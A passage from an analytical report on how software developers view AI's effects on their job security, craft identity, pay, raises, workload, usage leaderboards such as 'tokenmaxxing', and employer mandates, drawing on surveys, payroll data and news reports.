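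But the seniors were confident partly because they had a low opinion of the tools. One of them said some of the older engineers thought ChatGPT was "just a parlour trick". Company policy also discouraged staff from using it for official work, and engineers who had not seen AI do their job well had little reason to feel replaceable.

Experience seems to have reassured developers less by 2026. Alami and colleagues interviewed ten engineers, nine of whom had at least ten years in the industry, and all ten described damage to their craft identity. These interviews do not show that seniors suffer more than juniors, because only one of the ten was new to the industry.

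Mali and colleagues found that programmers with at least five years' experience rated programming 0.64 points lower with AI than without it, on average across the 26 items. For less experienced programmers, the difference was 0.10. The experienced group reported larger losses on 23 of the items, including deep focus and control over design.

The less experienced group had only 14 people, though, and eight of them were students. Twelve of the 14 had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little to compare programming with AI to. About half of the gap between the groups comes from experienced programmers giving higher ratings to programming without AI. Mali and colleagues did not plan the comparison before collecting the data, and they did not ask whether anyone feared for their job.

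These studies conflict less if developers' fear of losing their jobs is separate from their sense of losing the craft. Seniority may make developers more confident of staying employed, but also give them more to miss when AI takes over the coding. Mali and colleagues describe a survey of 3,380 developers by Zakharov and colleagues, in which more experienced developers tended to see AI as a junior colleague or a generator of content, while less experienced ones mainly saw it as a teacher. It is easier to feel superior to AI as a junior colleague than as a teacher, but senior developers who love coding may not want to spend the day supervising it.

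Confidence may not rise steadily with experience either. Woollacott reports that the developers in the Adaptavist survey also complained of a squeeze on people in mid-career.

It is unclear whether the senior developers of 2023 stayed confident, because the researchers interviewed them only once. Vella and Blincoe, whose work Mali and colleagues summarise, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84 per cent said AI had made them more productive. Among those who answered both surveys, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, their mental load or the feedback they got while working rose from 14 to 27 per cent.

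## What do developers say about their pay, and do pay records agree?

Developers complain less about pay cuts than about doing more work for the same salary. In American records, their base pay has changed little since AI coding tools arrived, although the raises that came with promotions shrank in 2026, and base pay has grown a little more slowly for people who stayed in AI-exposed jobs. The complaint and the records can both be right, because base pay excludes shares and bonuses and doesn't reflect hours worked.

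### More work for the same salary

About half of the tech workers Segal and Rachitsky surveyed worried that AI would bring more work for the same pay. One kept being given more work because AI made it possible, and could no longer keep up the quality without burning out. Another said AI had set "a new denominator for the job", which rose every month. Neither mentioned a pay cut, but their employers expected more for the same pay.

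*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Of those who answered, 31 per cent thought the efficiency gains from AI might put downward pressure on salaries, 45 per cent did not, and the remaining quarter or so took neither side. Fewer, 21 per cent, expected AI to take over their role within five years, while 54 per cent thought the job market might shrink.

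The respondents were volunteers, and fewer than 200 answered each of these questions. Even with a random sample of that size, the 31 per cent could be off by about seven points in either direction. It is also lower than Segal and Rachitsky's figure, but they measured a different worry. A developer who expects a flat salary and a longer task list would agree with the statement about more work for the same pay, but might well disagree that salaries will fall.

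About 95 per cent of the people Giray and colleagues asked about productivity thought AI had increased theirs, but most teams had no objective measure of productivity or quality. Developers who get more done with AI may therefore have no figures to take to a pay review, and managers may have none to justify expecting more output.

### How IT workers reason about pay

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, asked people in three kinds of work about their jobs now and in an imagined future with AI. Eight worked in IT, most of them as software or machine-learning engineers. The interviews took place between January and April 2024, before coding agents were common. The IT workers judged their pay against local market rates for similar jobs, and five were satisfied with it while three were not.

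They disagreed about how AI would affect their future pay. Three thought they would learn more and become more valuable. One expected no change, because everybody would use AI and nobody would earn extra for it. Two wondered whether a lower salary would make sense if AI shortened their working week. Another expected companies to recover the cost of AI from the payroll, so that the effect on the budget would fall "on the human part, not on the AI part".

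That last prediction could come true even if AI can't replace anyone, because paying for AI could use money that would otherwise have gone on salaries. Three of the eight healthcare workers whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed expected hospitals to spend salary money on AI. One restaurant worker expected the opposite, reasoning that because robots would be expensive, a person could ask for a higher wage and still cost less.

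The restaurant worker's reasoning also shows why a developer might worry. An employer has little reason to pay someone much more than it would cost to get the same work done another way. Sumner's port of Bun, for example, would otherwise have needed three engineers, and it cost about 40 per cent of what they would earn in a year at the American median wage. An employer with that alternative can more easily refuse a developer a raise. But most work is harder to hand over than the Bun port.

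### Who has lost a raise to AI?

Developers rarely link a particular pay decision to being replaceable. None of the comments that Segal and Rachitsky quote mentions a refused raise or a reduced offer, and the IT workers in the interviews were talking about an imagined future. The belief that employers use fear to hold pay down is easier to find. Dash (2026), who writes about the technology industry, argues that constant layoffs are a deliberate strategy to make tech workers accept lower salaries and benefits. Employers seldom announce such a motive, so the claim is hard to check. Fear of layoffs could also hold pay down whether or not AI caused the layoffs.

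The clearest case of AI costing people a raise is at Teradata, a cloud software company. *A CEO denied raises to spend money on AI instead* (Munis, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company told its 5,100 employees they would not get their annual raise that year, usually 2 to 4 per cent. Its chief executive, Steve McMillan, wrote that Teradata would fund its AI investment "by reallocating the budget from 2026 annual salary adjustments". Outlook Business' *Teradata informed employees in January about halting annual salary increases for 2026* adds that staff could still receive bonuses and shares, and that the freeze did not apply in countries where the law requires salary adjustments.

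A developer on $150,000 who misses a 3 per cent raise loses $4,500 in the first year, and later raises start from a lower base. With inflation at 3.8 per cent, the rate Munis gives, an unchanged salary buys nearly 4 per cent less after a year. But Teradata's staff in general lost their raises, including those whose work AI can't do. They lost them because AI was expensive, which is a different grievance from being easy to replace.

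Other employers may be making the same trade. Munis reports a survey by Resume Builder, a careers website, in which more than half of 866 business leaders planned to cut employees' compensation and spend the money on AI. The survey covered business in general, and the leaders may not have carried out their plans. Stacie Haller, Resume Builder's chief career adviser, thinks some companies may be withholding raises so that people quit and the companies can avoid mass layoffs. If so, pay and job security are connected after all, because these companies are holding down pay to reduce staff.

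Few developers would know whether AI had held down their pay. Jared Pope, an employment lawyer, told Munis that telling staff their raises are paying for AI could make them leave, even if it's true. Employers therefore have a reason to give a vaguer explanation, or none. A developer who feels replaceable and never asks for a raise has no employer decision to report. These two possibilities could help explain why accounts are so scarce, but they don't show that there are many hidden cases.

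The closest source to an employer's view is *Tech Salary Benchmarks for Employers 2026* from Pave, which advises employers and sells pay data and software. It states that AI tools reduce "the leverage of junior contributors" and warns that employers whose pay bands treat all levels alike will overpay at the lowest levels and underpay at the highest. "Leverage" here may mean juniors' output rather than their bargaining power, but an employer who followed the advice would offer new developers less, partly because of AI.

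Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey of the general workforce in which workers who resist AI earn $65,645 on average, about 20 per cent less than the $81,526 earned by those who embrace it. Of the resisters, 45 per cent said they held back for fear of becoming replaceable. But jobs in which AI is useful already tend to pay better, so the gap doesn't show that resisting AI lowers pay. The gap is even weaker evidence about developers, because most of them already use the tools.

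### What has happened to base pay

The largest set of records shows that employers have changed whom they hire much more than what they pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track the annual base pay of several million American employees up to June 2026. They found little difference in inflation-adjusted pay trends between jobs with high and low AI exposure, or between younger and older workers. Over the same period, young people's employment growth in more exposed and less exposed jobs diverged by about 20 percentage points.

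An average can mislead if the mix of workers changes, so they also looked at two narrower groups. Among people who had stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious connection with AI exposure, while for older new hires it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere.

The result for people who stayed comes closest to supporting the complaint about smaller raises. An experienced developer who remained at one company may well have fallen behind a new outside hire in pay. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these pay differences as small compared with the change in employment. The exposed jobs also include many outside software development. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their findings are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused any of the changes.

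Developers were also a slight exception in that, after ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, although the difference had narrowed by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with employers using AI to drive down young developers' salaries. But as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, the same pattern would appear if firms had mainly stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors.

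They offer two reasons why base pay might move so little. One draws on work by the economists Autor and Thompson, who argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If AI does the routine part of a developer's job, the remaining work needs more expertise, fewer people can do it, and pay can rise even as jobs disappear. If it does the expert part, more people can do what is left, and pay can fall. Both may be happening at once, with their effects on pay cancelling out. The other is that wages are slow to change. Leaving a vacancy unfilled attracts far less attention than cutting current employees' salaries.

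Crane and Soto reached a similar conclusion about coders, using the US household survey. They plotted the average wage, limiting the influence of extreme values, and saw no break in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They concluded that the effect had mainly been on the number of coders, not their wages. The wage analysis was a short check in a study about employment, and they warned that a growing share of older or more experienced workers could have hidden a change in pay.

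Official wage statistics look slightly worse for developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' median wage for developers rose by 2.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, compared with 3.0 per cent for all American jobs. The wage needed to be in the top tenth of developers rose by only 1.5 per cent, to $214,670. The May 2024 median, $133,080, comes from *Software Developers salary*, a web page that reproduces the Bureau's data.

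These figures are poor at detecting a sudden change. As Crane and Soto point out, the survey behind them averages three years of answers, so the published figure would show only part of any sharp drop in developers' pay in the latest year. The figures also stop in May 2025, before most developers were using agents.

### Raises and promotions in 2026

Pay data from private companies are more recent and include promotions and shares. Pave's *How the AI Era Is Reshaping Merit Cycles* (2026) uses annual pay reviews at more than 200 companies with over 100,000 employees. In research and development (R&D), which includes engineers and data scientists, the median raise for people promoted in the first half of 2026 was 7.7 per cent, down from 9.9 per cent in 2025 and the smallest of any department. On a salary of $150,000, that is a raise of $11,550 instead of $14,850.

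People who weren't promoted got about the same raise as the year before, or slightly more. The table shows the median raises for R&D as a whole and for two groups within it.

| Group | Raise without promotion | Raise with promotion |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D staff | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| AI and machine-learning engineers | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Data scientists | 3.9% | 5% |

Pave interprets this as money moving from promotions to annual raises. Its figures only partly support that interpretation, because R&D's ordinary raises barely changed while its promotion raises fell by more than a fifth. Unless companies made up the difference in shares, an engineer promoted in 2026 gained less from it than one promoted a year earlier. With prices rising at 3.8 per cent, an ordinary raise of 3.7 per cent left the typical engineer's real pay about the same.

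AI is only one possible reason for small raises. SHRM (2025), an association of human resources professionals, reported that the average merit increase across American employers in 2025 was 3.2 per cent, slightly less than they had planned. In Pave's *2026 Merit Cycle Report* (2026), the median raise for all eligible employees fell to 3.4 per cent. Engineers who weren't promoted therefore got slightly larger raises than most of their colleagues.

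Employers also have less need to compete for people who aren't leaving. According to Pave, staff turnover at public companies has fallen by 26 per cent in two years. Changing jobs, or threatening to, is one of the main ways to get a large raise. Developers who stay because they are nervous about the market give up that option, whatever made them nervous.

### Who earns a premium for AI skills

Some engineers have gained from AI. In the same press release, Pave reports that AI and machine-learning engineers earn 19 per cent more than their R&D peers. Competition for them is strongest among firms that build AI products. *As AI threatens to replace tech jobs, startups are desperate* (Fore, 2026) describes some startups paying technically skilled graduates more than $300,000.

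The premium depends heavily on seniority. AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real* summarises figures for the third quarter of 2025 from Levels.fyi, a site that collects data on tech workers' pay. Entry-level AI engineers earned about 6 per cent more than other engineers at their level, down from 11 per cent in 2024. At staff level, a senior rank for engineers who don't manage people, the premium rose from 16 to 19 per cent. This is a second-hand report, but it fits Pave's finding that AI engineers get larger ordinary raises.

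The AI engineers in these comparisons usually build AI systems, while most developers only use them. We therefore can't tell from the premium whether a developer who writes web pages with Claude earns more than one who writes them by hand. The IT worker who told Ghosh and colleagues that AI would become a normal tool gave a good reason to doubt that the Claude user earns more. Employers pay extra for a skill while it is scarce, and nearly every developer is now learning to use AI.

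The premium also raises average pay. If a company gives its AI engineers large raises and its other engineers small ones, average engineering pay can keep up with inflation while most engineers' pay falls behind. A developer who reads that engineering salaries are rising may be seeing the effect of raises given to another team.

### How an average can hide a pay cut

Average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people drop out of the average. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) reports that, at the more than 9,000 companies in its data, the share of software engineers in entry-level roles fell from 22.9 per cent in late 2023 to 16.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The share in senior roles rose from 9.1 to 11.6 per cent.

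Suppose entry-level engineers earn $110,000, senior engineers $230,000 and everyone in between $160,000, and that these salaries stay the same. The salaries are invented, but the shares come from Pave.

| | Entry level | Middle | Senior | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 22.9% | 68.0% | 9.1% | about $154,900 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 16.7% | 71.7% | 11.6% | about $159,800 |

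The average rises by about 3 per cent although nobody has had a raise. If every engineer's salary had also fallen by 3 per cent, the average would be back at about $154,900, and a chart of average wages would show a flat line. Crane and Soto raise this problem with their own result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' narrower groups deal with part of the problem. For people who stay at the same firm, the comparison follows the same person over time, so having fewer juniors can't raise the measured pay. New hires are harder to compare because employers may have become choosier. If a firm that once hired ten graduates at $110,000 now hires only the best two at the same salary, its starting pay looks unchanged, but it is getting stronger candidates for the money.

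Changes in the mix of workers can also lower median pay. Computer programmers earned a median of $100,390 in 2025, far less than software developers, so reclassifying programmers as developers can lower the developers' median without anyone losing pay. Moves between industries have similar effects. The median developer at a software publisher earned $164,550, compared with $132,050 at firms that design computer systems for clients.

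Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because they show what employers offer for new work. Fortune cites research by the economist Slok that finds wages offered for AI-exposed work are falling gradually. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear connection between exposure and real starting pay for young hires. The two measures can differ because successful candidates sometimes negotiate a different wage from the one offered. Neither result is specific to developers.

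### What base salary leaves out

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' pay figures exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. The researchers acknowledge that these extras are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI, which include software development.

A developer might earn a $150,000 salary and $50,000 a year in shares. If the employer halves the share grant, total pay falls by 12.5 per cent, from $200,000 to $175,000, but the base salary in the payroll data doesn't change. Employers can save money this way without cutting salaries, and developers who complain that their pay has got worse may be describing such cuts.

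Base salary data can also make pay look worse than it is. Teradata froze base pay in 2026, but staff could still earn bonuses and shares. The data would show the freeze but not a bonus large enough to make up for it.

Shares are also becoming a way to reward some developers much more than others. Pave found that 30 per cent of R&D staff rated as meeting expectations receive regular share grants, compared with 22 per cent in administration and 13 per cent in sales and marketing. Developers with this rating therefore do better than staff in those departments, but most still get none. Pave also reports that companies reward their best performers mainly in shares. Two developers in the same salary band can therefore have very different total pay, which a comparison of base pay would miss.

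No public record tracks individual American developers' total pay closely enough to show whether their shares and bonuses have risen or fallen since 2022. Segal and Rachitsky say that tech compensation "has climbed" but give no figures.

### The same salary over a longer week

A developer's salary can also stay the same while their hours increase. Someone who earns $150,000 for 40 hours a week over 48 weeks works 1,920 hours a year, for about $78 an hour. If the week lengthens to 48 hours, the total rises to 2,304 hours and hourly pay falls by nearly 17 per cent, to about $65, although the annual salary in the employer's records is unchanged.

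To get back to $78 an hour, this developer would need a 20 per cent raise, to $180,000 a year. The ordinary R&D raise of 3.7 per cent would bring hourly pay to only about $67.50. For someone on a 40-hour week, working an extra hour and a half would cancel out that raise, even before inflation.

If AI shortened the week to 35 hours and the salary stayed at $150,000, hourly pay would rise from $78 to about $89. Cutting the salary to $131,250 would bring it back to $78. Five of the eight IT workers in the interviews expected AI to reduce their hours, which may be why two of them wondered whether their salaries should fall too. Another expected to work as long as before because new tasks would fill the time AI saved.

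Annual salary records don't include hours worked, so checking whether developers' weeks have lengthened requires surveys of working time. But the complaint about more output for the same pay doesn't depend on longer hours. If AI lets a developer finish twice as much in the same 40 hours, hourly pay is still $78, and the employer gets two weeks' work for one week's pay plus the cost of the tools. The developer has lost no money. Whether this is fair depends on who should get the gain and on how much of the extra work is checking code that an agent wrote.

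## What do developers say about how employers treat them?

Developers complain that employers order them to use AI, track how much they use it, expect more work from them because of it and seldom consult them. Several large American technology companies have confirmed parts of this. The evidence on workload comes mostly from volunteers, interviews and online discussions. Some developers find that AI has made their work easier.

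### Orders to use AI

In 2025 Ryan Salva, who oversees Google's coding tools, said AI was "unavoidable" in the daily work of the company's engineers, according to KSL's *Google says 90% of tech workers are now using AI at work*. He was describing how far Google had built AI into its code editors and documentation, which fell short of an order to use it. Meta was more formal. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in April, citing Business Insider.

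Because of these expectations, many developers have to use a tool they only partly trust. In the Google survey that prompted Salva's interview, 20 per cent of tech professionals trusted the quality of AI-written code "a lot", 46 per cent "somewhat" and 23 per cent "a little".

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyses what developers write on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News about "slop", low-quality material produced in quantity with AI. The researchers used Claude to sort 1,154 posts into 15 categories, and one researcher checked every label and changed 234. One category covers AI that developers have no real choice about using. One poster in that category described "a huge push for teams to adopt tools like Cursor", an AI code editor, and complained of the slop that followed.

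We can't tell from these posts how common the complaint is. Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "ai slop", which is usually a criticism, and they dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts are also from 2025, when coding tools were weaker.

Mandates do get people to try AI tools. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a company that offered its staff an AI assistant from March 2025 and saw little voluntary use. When the company set a quota of 200 queries, a large share of the employees who had never tried the assistant started using it. The quota covered other staff as well as developers. The researchers treat a first query as experimentation, because employees can fill a quota with questions unrelated to work.

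American tech workers may have another reason to comply. The polling company Gallup estimated that those who used AI at least monthly had about a 6 per cent chance of being laid off, against 18 per cent for those who used it less, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). The figures come from a February survey of more than 23,000 workers in all occupations. They don't show that using AI protects workers from layoffs, since a struggling company may be both slow to buy AI tools and quick to cut staff.

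### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026 some companies ranked staff by how much AI they used, and staff responded by inflating their use. Companies usually measured AI use in tokens, the words or parts of words that an AI model reads or writes. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, defines tokenmaxxing as using as many tokens as possible in the belief that more AI use means better output. It traces the practice to a leaderboard at Meta and names Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that followed.

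Fortune (2026) reported in May that an employee built Meta's leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded the use of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per worker, far more than anyone could read. The totals are this high partly because agents reread the same code at each step, and some employees kept agents working for hours to raise their use.

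Accounts differ on how the leaderboard ended. Its maker wrote that people had shared the data outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that it had not asked for the removal. LeadDev writes that Meta shut the leaderboard down because it was concerned about rewarding token use. Meta reportedly has an official dashboard of token use, aimed at software engineers. In January it changed its performance reviews so that top performers could earn bonuses of 200 per cent or more. Neither fact shows that Meta pays people for using tokens, but an engineer who had heard about the "core expectation" could easily suspect it.

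Amazon tried to dispel that suspicion by telling employees that their token counts would not affect their reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they feared managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Fortune (2026) reported in July that employees at Amazon and Meta gave AI useless tasks to climb the rankings. Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon then retired its dashboard, KiroRank.

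The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter column, describes similar behaviour at Microsoft. Very senior engineers who had previously written little code made the top five of the company's leaderboard of AI use, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings made the top 20. One engineer had no interest in the rankings but used extra tokens to avoid being seen as a low user.

That engineer's fear explains why tokenmaxxing can spread without any bonus. If managers can see usage figures, nobody wants to be at the bottom, and each person who inflates their use lowers the others' ranking. Tokenmaxxing also costs money, and Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by July. Only 19 per cent of respondents to LeadDev's survey for its 2026 report on AI called tokenmaxxing effective.

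### Higher targets

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer publicly announced a "2× mandate", which required engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is code that a developer submits for colleagues to approve, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses records provided by the company, which it doesn't name, to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed.

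Earlier research gave little reason to expect output to double. The most similar study found about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when developers used AI most. A study in the public sector found no significant change, and a trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down by 19 per cent. Newer tools can do far more, but as the title of the 2× study suggests, people still have to review the code and can't do so as fast as AI writes it.

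Developers can also easily inflate their pull request counts by splitting one change into three, which adds nothing to the product.

Developers without a formal target describe the same pressure. One told de Souza Santos and colleagues that bosses now assumed everything could be finished much faster and were "giving me more work to do in less time". At the Danish company that Alami and colleagues studied, nobody had to use AI, but one person still said, "you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more".

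*At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "do more with less" trap. When managers see AI produce code quickly, they may expect features sooner or give developers more projects at once, while productivity figures leave out the time developers spend supervising the AI. The paper argues that researchers have studied developers' speed and neglected their well-being. It is a position paper with no new data, so it supports the complaint only by explaining how the problem could arise.

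They propose studying it with the job demands-resources model from workplace psychology, which separates what strains people at work from what helps them cope. AI can be a resource for a developer who uses it to finish a tedious task and go home on time, or a demand on one whose manager responds to the quick finish by assigning two more tasks. If this is right, the same tool could reduce stress in one team and increase it in another.

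### Longer hours

In *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds* (October 2026), Constantin reported that 59 per cent of tech respondents to a survey by Web Summit, a technology conference, said AI had increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't always mean longer hours, though, and there is less evidence on hours.

The best-known figures come from Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track software engineering. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, it studied more than 500 developers, who merged 27.2 per cent more pull requests and made 19.6 per cent more commits (saved batches of code changes) outside their normal hours. Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, says interviews suggested that people worked longer because they felt pressure to get more done, though the study doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

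Commits are a poor measure of time worked. If AI makes all the work 27 per cent faster, a developer who used to make 20 evening commits a month will make about 25 with the same habits and hours. The interviews are therefore better evidence of longer hours than the 19.6 per cent figure.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied an American tech company with 200 staff for eight months and interviewed 40 people, including engineers, designers and operations staff. The company had not required staff to use AI, but employees took on more tasks, worked faster and worked more hours. Some began prompting AI during lunch, breaks and meetings, and some found that time off no longer refreshed them as much.

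Developers report the longest hours at the companies that build AI. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* summarises BBC interviews in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described pushes of more than 90 hours a week that lasted for weeks. A former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. Neither company responded to the BBC. These hours come from the race to release new models, and staff might work just as long if they wrote all their code by hand.

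OpenAI has encouraged other companies to try a four-day week without cutting pay, but the former employee said the company had not tried one itself. According to a TechSpot headline from August 2026, Meta's chief technology officer said employees should use the time AI saves to do more work and called a request for extra days off "very dumb".

### Is the work easier or harder?

Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 practitioners in nine organisations for *The Illusion of Relief*. The practitioners said AI saved them time, but they also spent effort giving it context, writing prompts, and reviewing and correcting its output. The researchers could not determine whether total effort had gone up or down.

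Developers in *Beyond Productivity* (2026) tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort than working without it. In a controlled experiment from the same project, GitHub Copilot made the work feel lighter, as long as the way of using it suited the task.

These results are compatible with complaints of overwork, because the studies covered individual tasks and the complaints are about the whole week's work. If a task that took four hours now takes three, including the checking, it is easier. But if a manager who used to assign ten such tasks a week now assigns fourteen, the week grows from 40 hours to 42. The developer then benefits from the tool but objects to the manager's decision.

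### Thinner teams and more to check

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that AI will let smaller teams do more work. Developers on smaller teams say that somebody has to do the remaining work. One respondent in the technostress study had to take over data science work after layoffs they attributed to AI. An engineer in the Web Summit survey wrote that "no entry level developers are being hired", which leaves the routine work to existing staff.

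AI isn't the only reason for thin teams. A poster quoted by Baltes and colleagues blamed worsening documentation on layoffs of the staff who maintained it, but said those layoffs began in 2022, before most developers used AI tools. Amin Shali, a former Google employee, told the BBC that the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects and that other engineering systems then failed more often. Engineers sometimes worked through the night to deal with the failures. Shali left in May 2026, and a Google spokesperson declined to comment.

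Reviewers notice the extra load most. One team in the online discussions had six people to review 30 pull requests a day. If each review takes half an hour, every reviewer spends two and a half hours a day on them. Reviewers also complained that colleagues submitted code they hadn't read. One felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", and another felt that the author was using reviewers to find out what to ask the AI next.

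Baltes and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource until it is ruined for everyone. A developer who submits unread code saves time but makes more work for the reviewers. The complaint is mainly about colleagues, but posters often blamed the incentives. Such pressures, including cost-cutting and measures that reward quantity, were the most common topic, appearing in 256 of the 978 labelled posts.

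The remedies that posters describe take little effort. Some teams refuse to review more than 500 lines at a time or make authors review their own code first, and some organisations have a written rule that the author is responsible for the code, however it was produced. Rewarding developers for the number of pull requests they merge would undermine all of these remedies.

### Little say

Meta staff told the BBC that the company had moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which they called being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," one former employee said. Some of the teams were building systems to do work that people normally do, and the former employee described colleagues "trying to replicate humans doing jobs". Meta has reportedly softened the practice since. It declined to comment.

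The account comes from one current and one former employee, so it may not be typical even of Meta. It still helps separate two grievances that pay records would not show. Being moved without a choice is a matter of procedural justice, the fairness of how an employer makes decisions. Amazon's staff had an informational grievance, because they didn't believe the explanation they were given of how the company would use their token counts.

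Some of this has little to do with AI. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey of tech workers, published in Lenny's Newsletter, manager quality was the strongest driver of burnout, as it had been the year before. Managers who explained little before 2023 are unlikely to explain an AI policy well.

### The TechEquity survey

The highest figures for stress come from advocates. TechEquity, a research and advocacy non-profit in Oakland, and What We Will, a workers' organisation, surveyed 373 people in the United States who described themselves as tech workers, not all of them employed. KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (December 2026) reports that 78 per cent said AI had increased stress at work. Of those in work, 64 per cent said AI had "significantly" changed their workplace and 76 per cent were concerned about its effect on job security. *Les pros de la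 Tech affirment que l'IA est synonyme de plus*, a French summary, reports that most respondents had a heavier workload.

One respondent felt "lobotomized" and was no longer sure of being able to code by hand.

The 76 per cent is more than three times the 22 per cent of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents who worried about losing their job to AI. The wording accounts for part of the gap, since people can be concerned about AI's effect on job security without expecting to lose their own job. Much of the rest is probably due to recruitment, because people who had lost a job, or feared they would, were more likely to hear of the survey and fill it in. What We Will says on the survey form that it began as a response to mass layoffs, and that the answers could support "pro-labor legislative campaigns". Margaret Gorlin, a researcher at What We Will, joined the project after Genentech laid her off.

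The form was also open to people in non-tech roles and to students looking for work, so the 373 respondents are not a sample of developers. It reached people without jobs, whom surveys of employees miss, but the percentages are best read as describing worried tech workers, not the whole industry.

### Why employers do it, and who welcomes it

Employers push AI partly because developers often don't adopt it when it is only offered, as happened at the company with the 200-query quota. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, by DORA, Google's software delivery research team, accepts that a leaderboard can encourage hesitant developers to explore, and points out that a team can't benefit from tools it never adopts. It still recommends concentrating on what the whole team can do rather than on maximizing token use.

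Ankit Jain, the founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management". A count of who has tried the tool helps a manager plan training in the first month, but once it can affect bonuses, it mostly reflects which developers are worried about theirs.

Many developers like the tools that employers are pushing. In DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, more than 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive, and staff at the company the Berkeley researchers studied started using AI without being told to. Even the Meta leaderboard began as an employee's project, which its maker called "a fun way for people to look at tokens". But developers who like a tool may still dislike being ordered to use it, and most people have mixed feelings about AI. Of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents, 77 per cent chose at least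 one positive and one negative emotion about it.

### How workers have responded

Some developers adapt quietly, like the Microsoft engineer who ran up token usage, and some leave. Hale (2026) reports that a growing number of skilled professionals have seen colleagues leave after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". Counting people who saw a colleague leave overstates departures, since a whole team can report the same one, and colleagues may not know why the person left.

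Organising is a newer response and a small one so far. What We Will grew out of the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour organisation with chapters in the United States and Europe. The group held an online meeting with speakers from Amazon, Pinterest and the Washington Post Tech Guild, according to its *About Us*. Its *Join Our Mass Call* offered advice on severance and unemployment benefits and promoted campaigns for a four-day week, retraining, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a say in AI policy.

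Unions have also begun to bargain over AI. Members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May 2026 for stronger AI protections, higher wages and guaranteed hybrid work. The Guild is best known for representing journalists, so the rally is weak evidence about developers. In the opinion article *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, Smith (2026) argues that tech workers need forms of organising that go beyond labour law and workplace issues.

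Researchers at the University of Washington spent five weeks discussing job searches and workplace organising with a group of tech workers after earlier layoffs, UW News (2025) reported. Participants often found tech work unfulfilling but planned to stay in it, which the study's lead author, Samuel So, called "cruel optimism".

Most of What We Will's demands are for laws and public programmes that would help people after a layoff. Its demands for a four-day week and a say in AI policy are closer to what employed developers complain about, and an employer could grant either without legislation.

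## Does feeling replaceable go with worse pay and treatment?

Researchers have not shown whether developers who feel replaceable by AI earn less, or are treated worse, than developers who feel secure. No published survey appears to have asked developers both how threatened they feel and how much they earn. The nearest studies are small. One links employers' plans for AI with worry about jobs, and another links fair decisions with satisfaction with job security.

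Several larger surveys covered both job fears and pay or treatment, but did not report how the answers were related. Neither Segal and Rachitsky nor Giray and colleagues reported whether the people who feared for their jobs also worried about pay. In the study by de Souza Santos and colleagues, answers covered nearly two themes on average, but the counts don't show how many of the 25 people who described new pressure from employers were among the 55 who doubted the career's future.

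Guizani and colleagues describe two older, even smaller surveys, one of 39 professionals in Brazil and one of 99 programmers. In both, most people felt no immediate threat to their jobs, though about half of the programmers worried about later effects, especially on entry-level work. From their description, neither survey covered pay.

### Employers' plans for AI and worry about jobs

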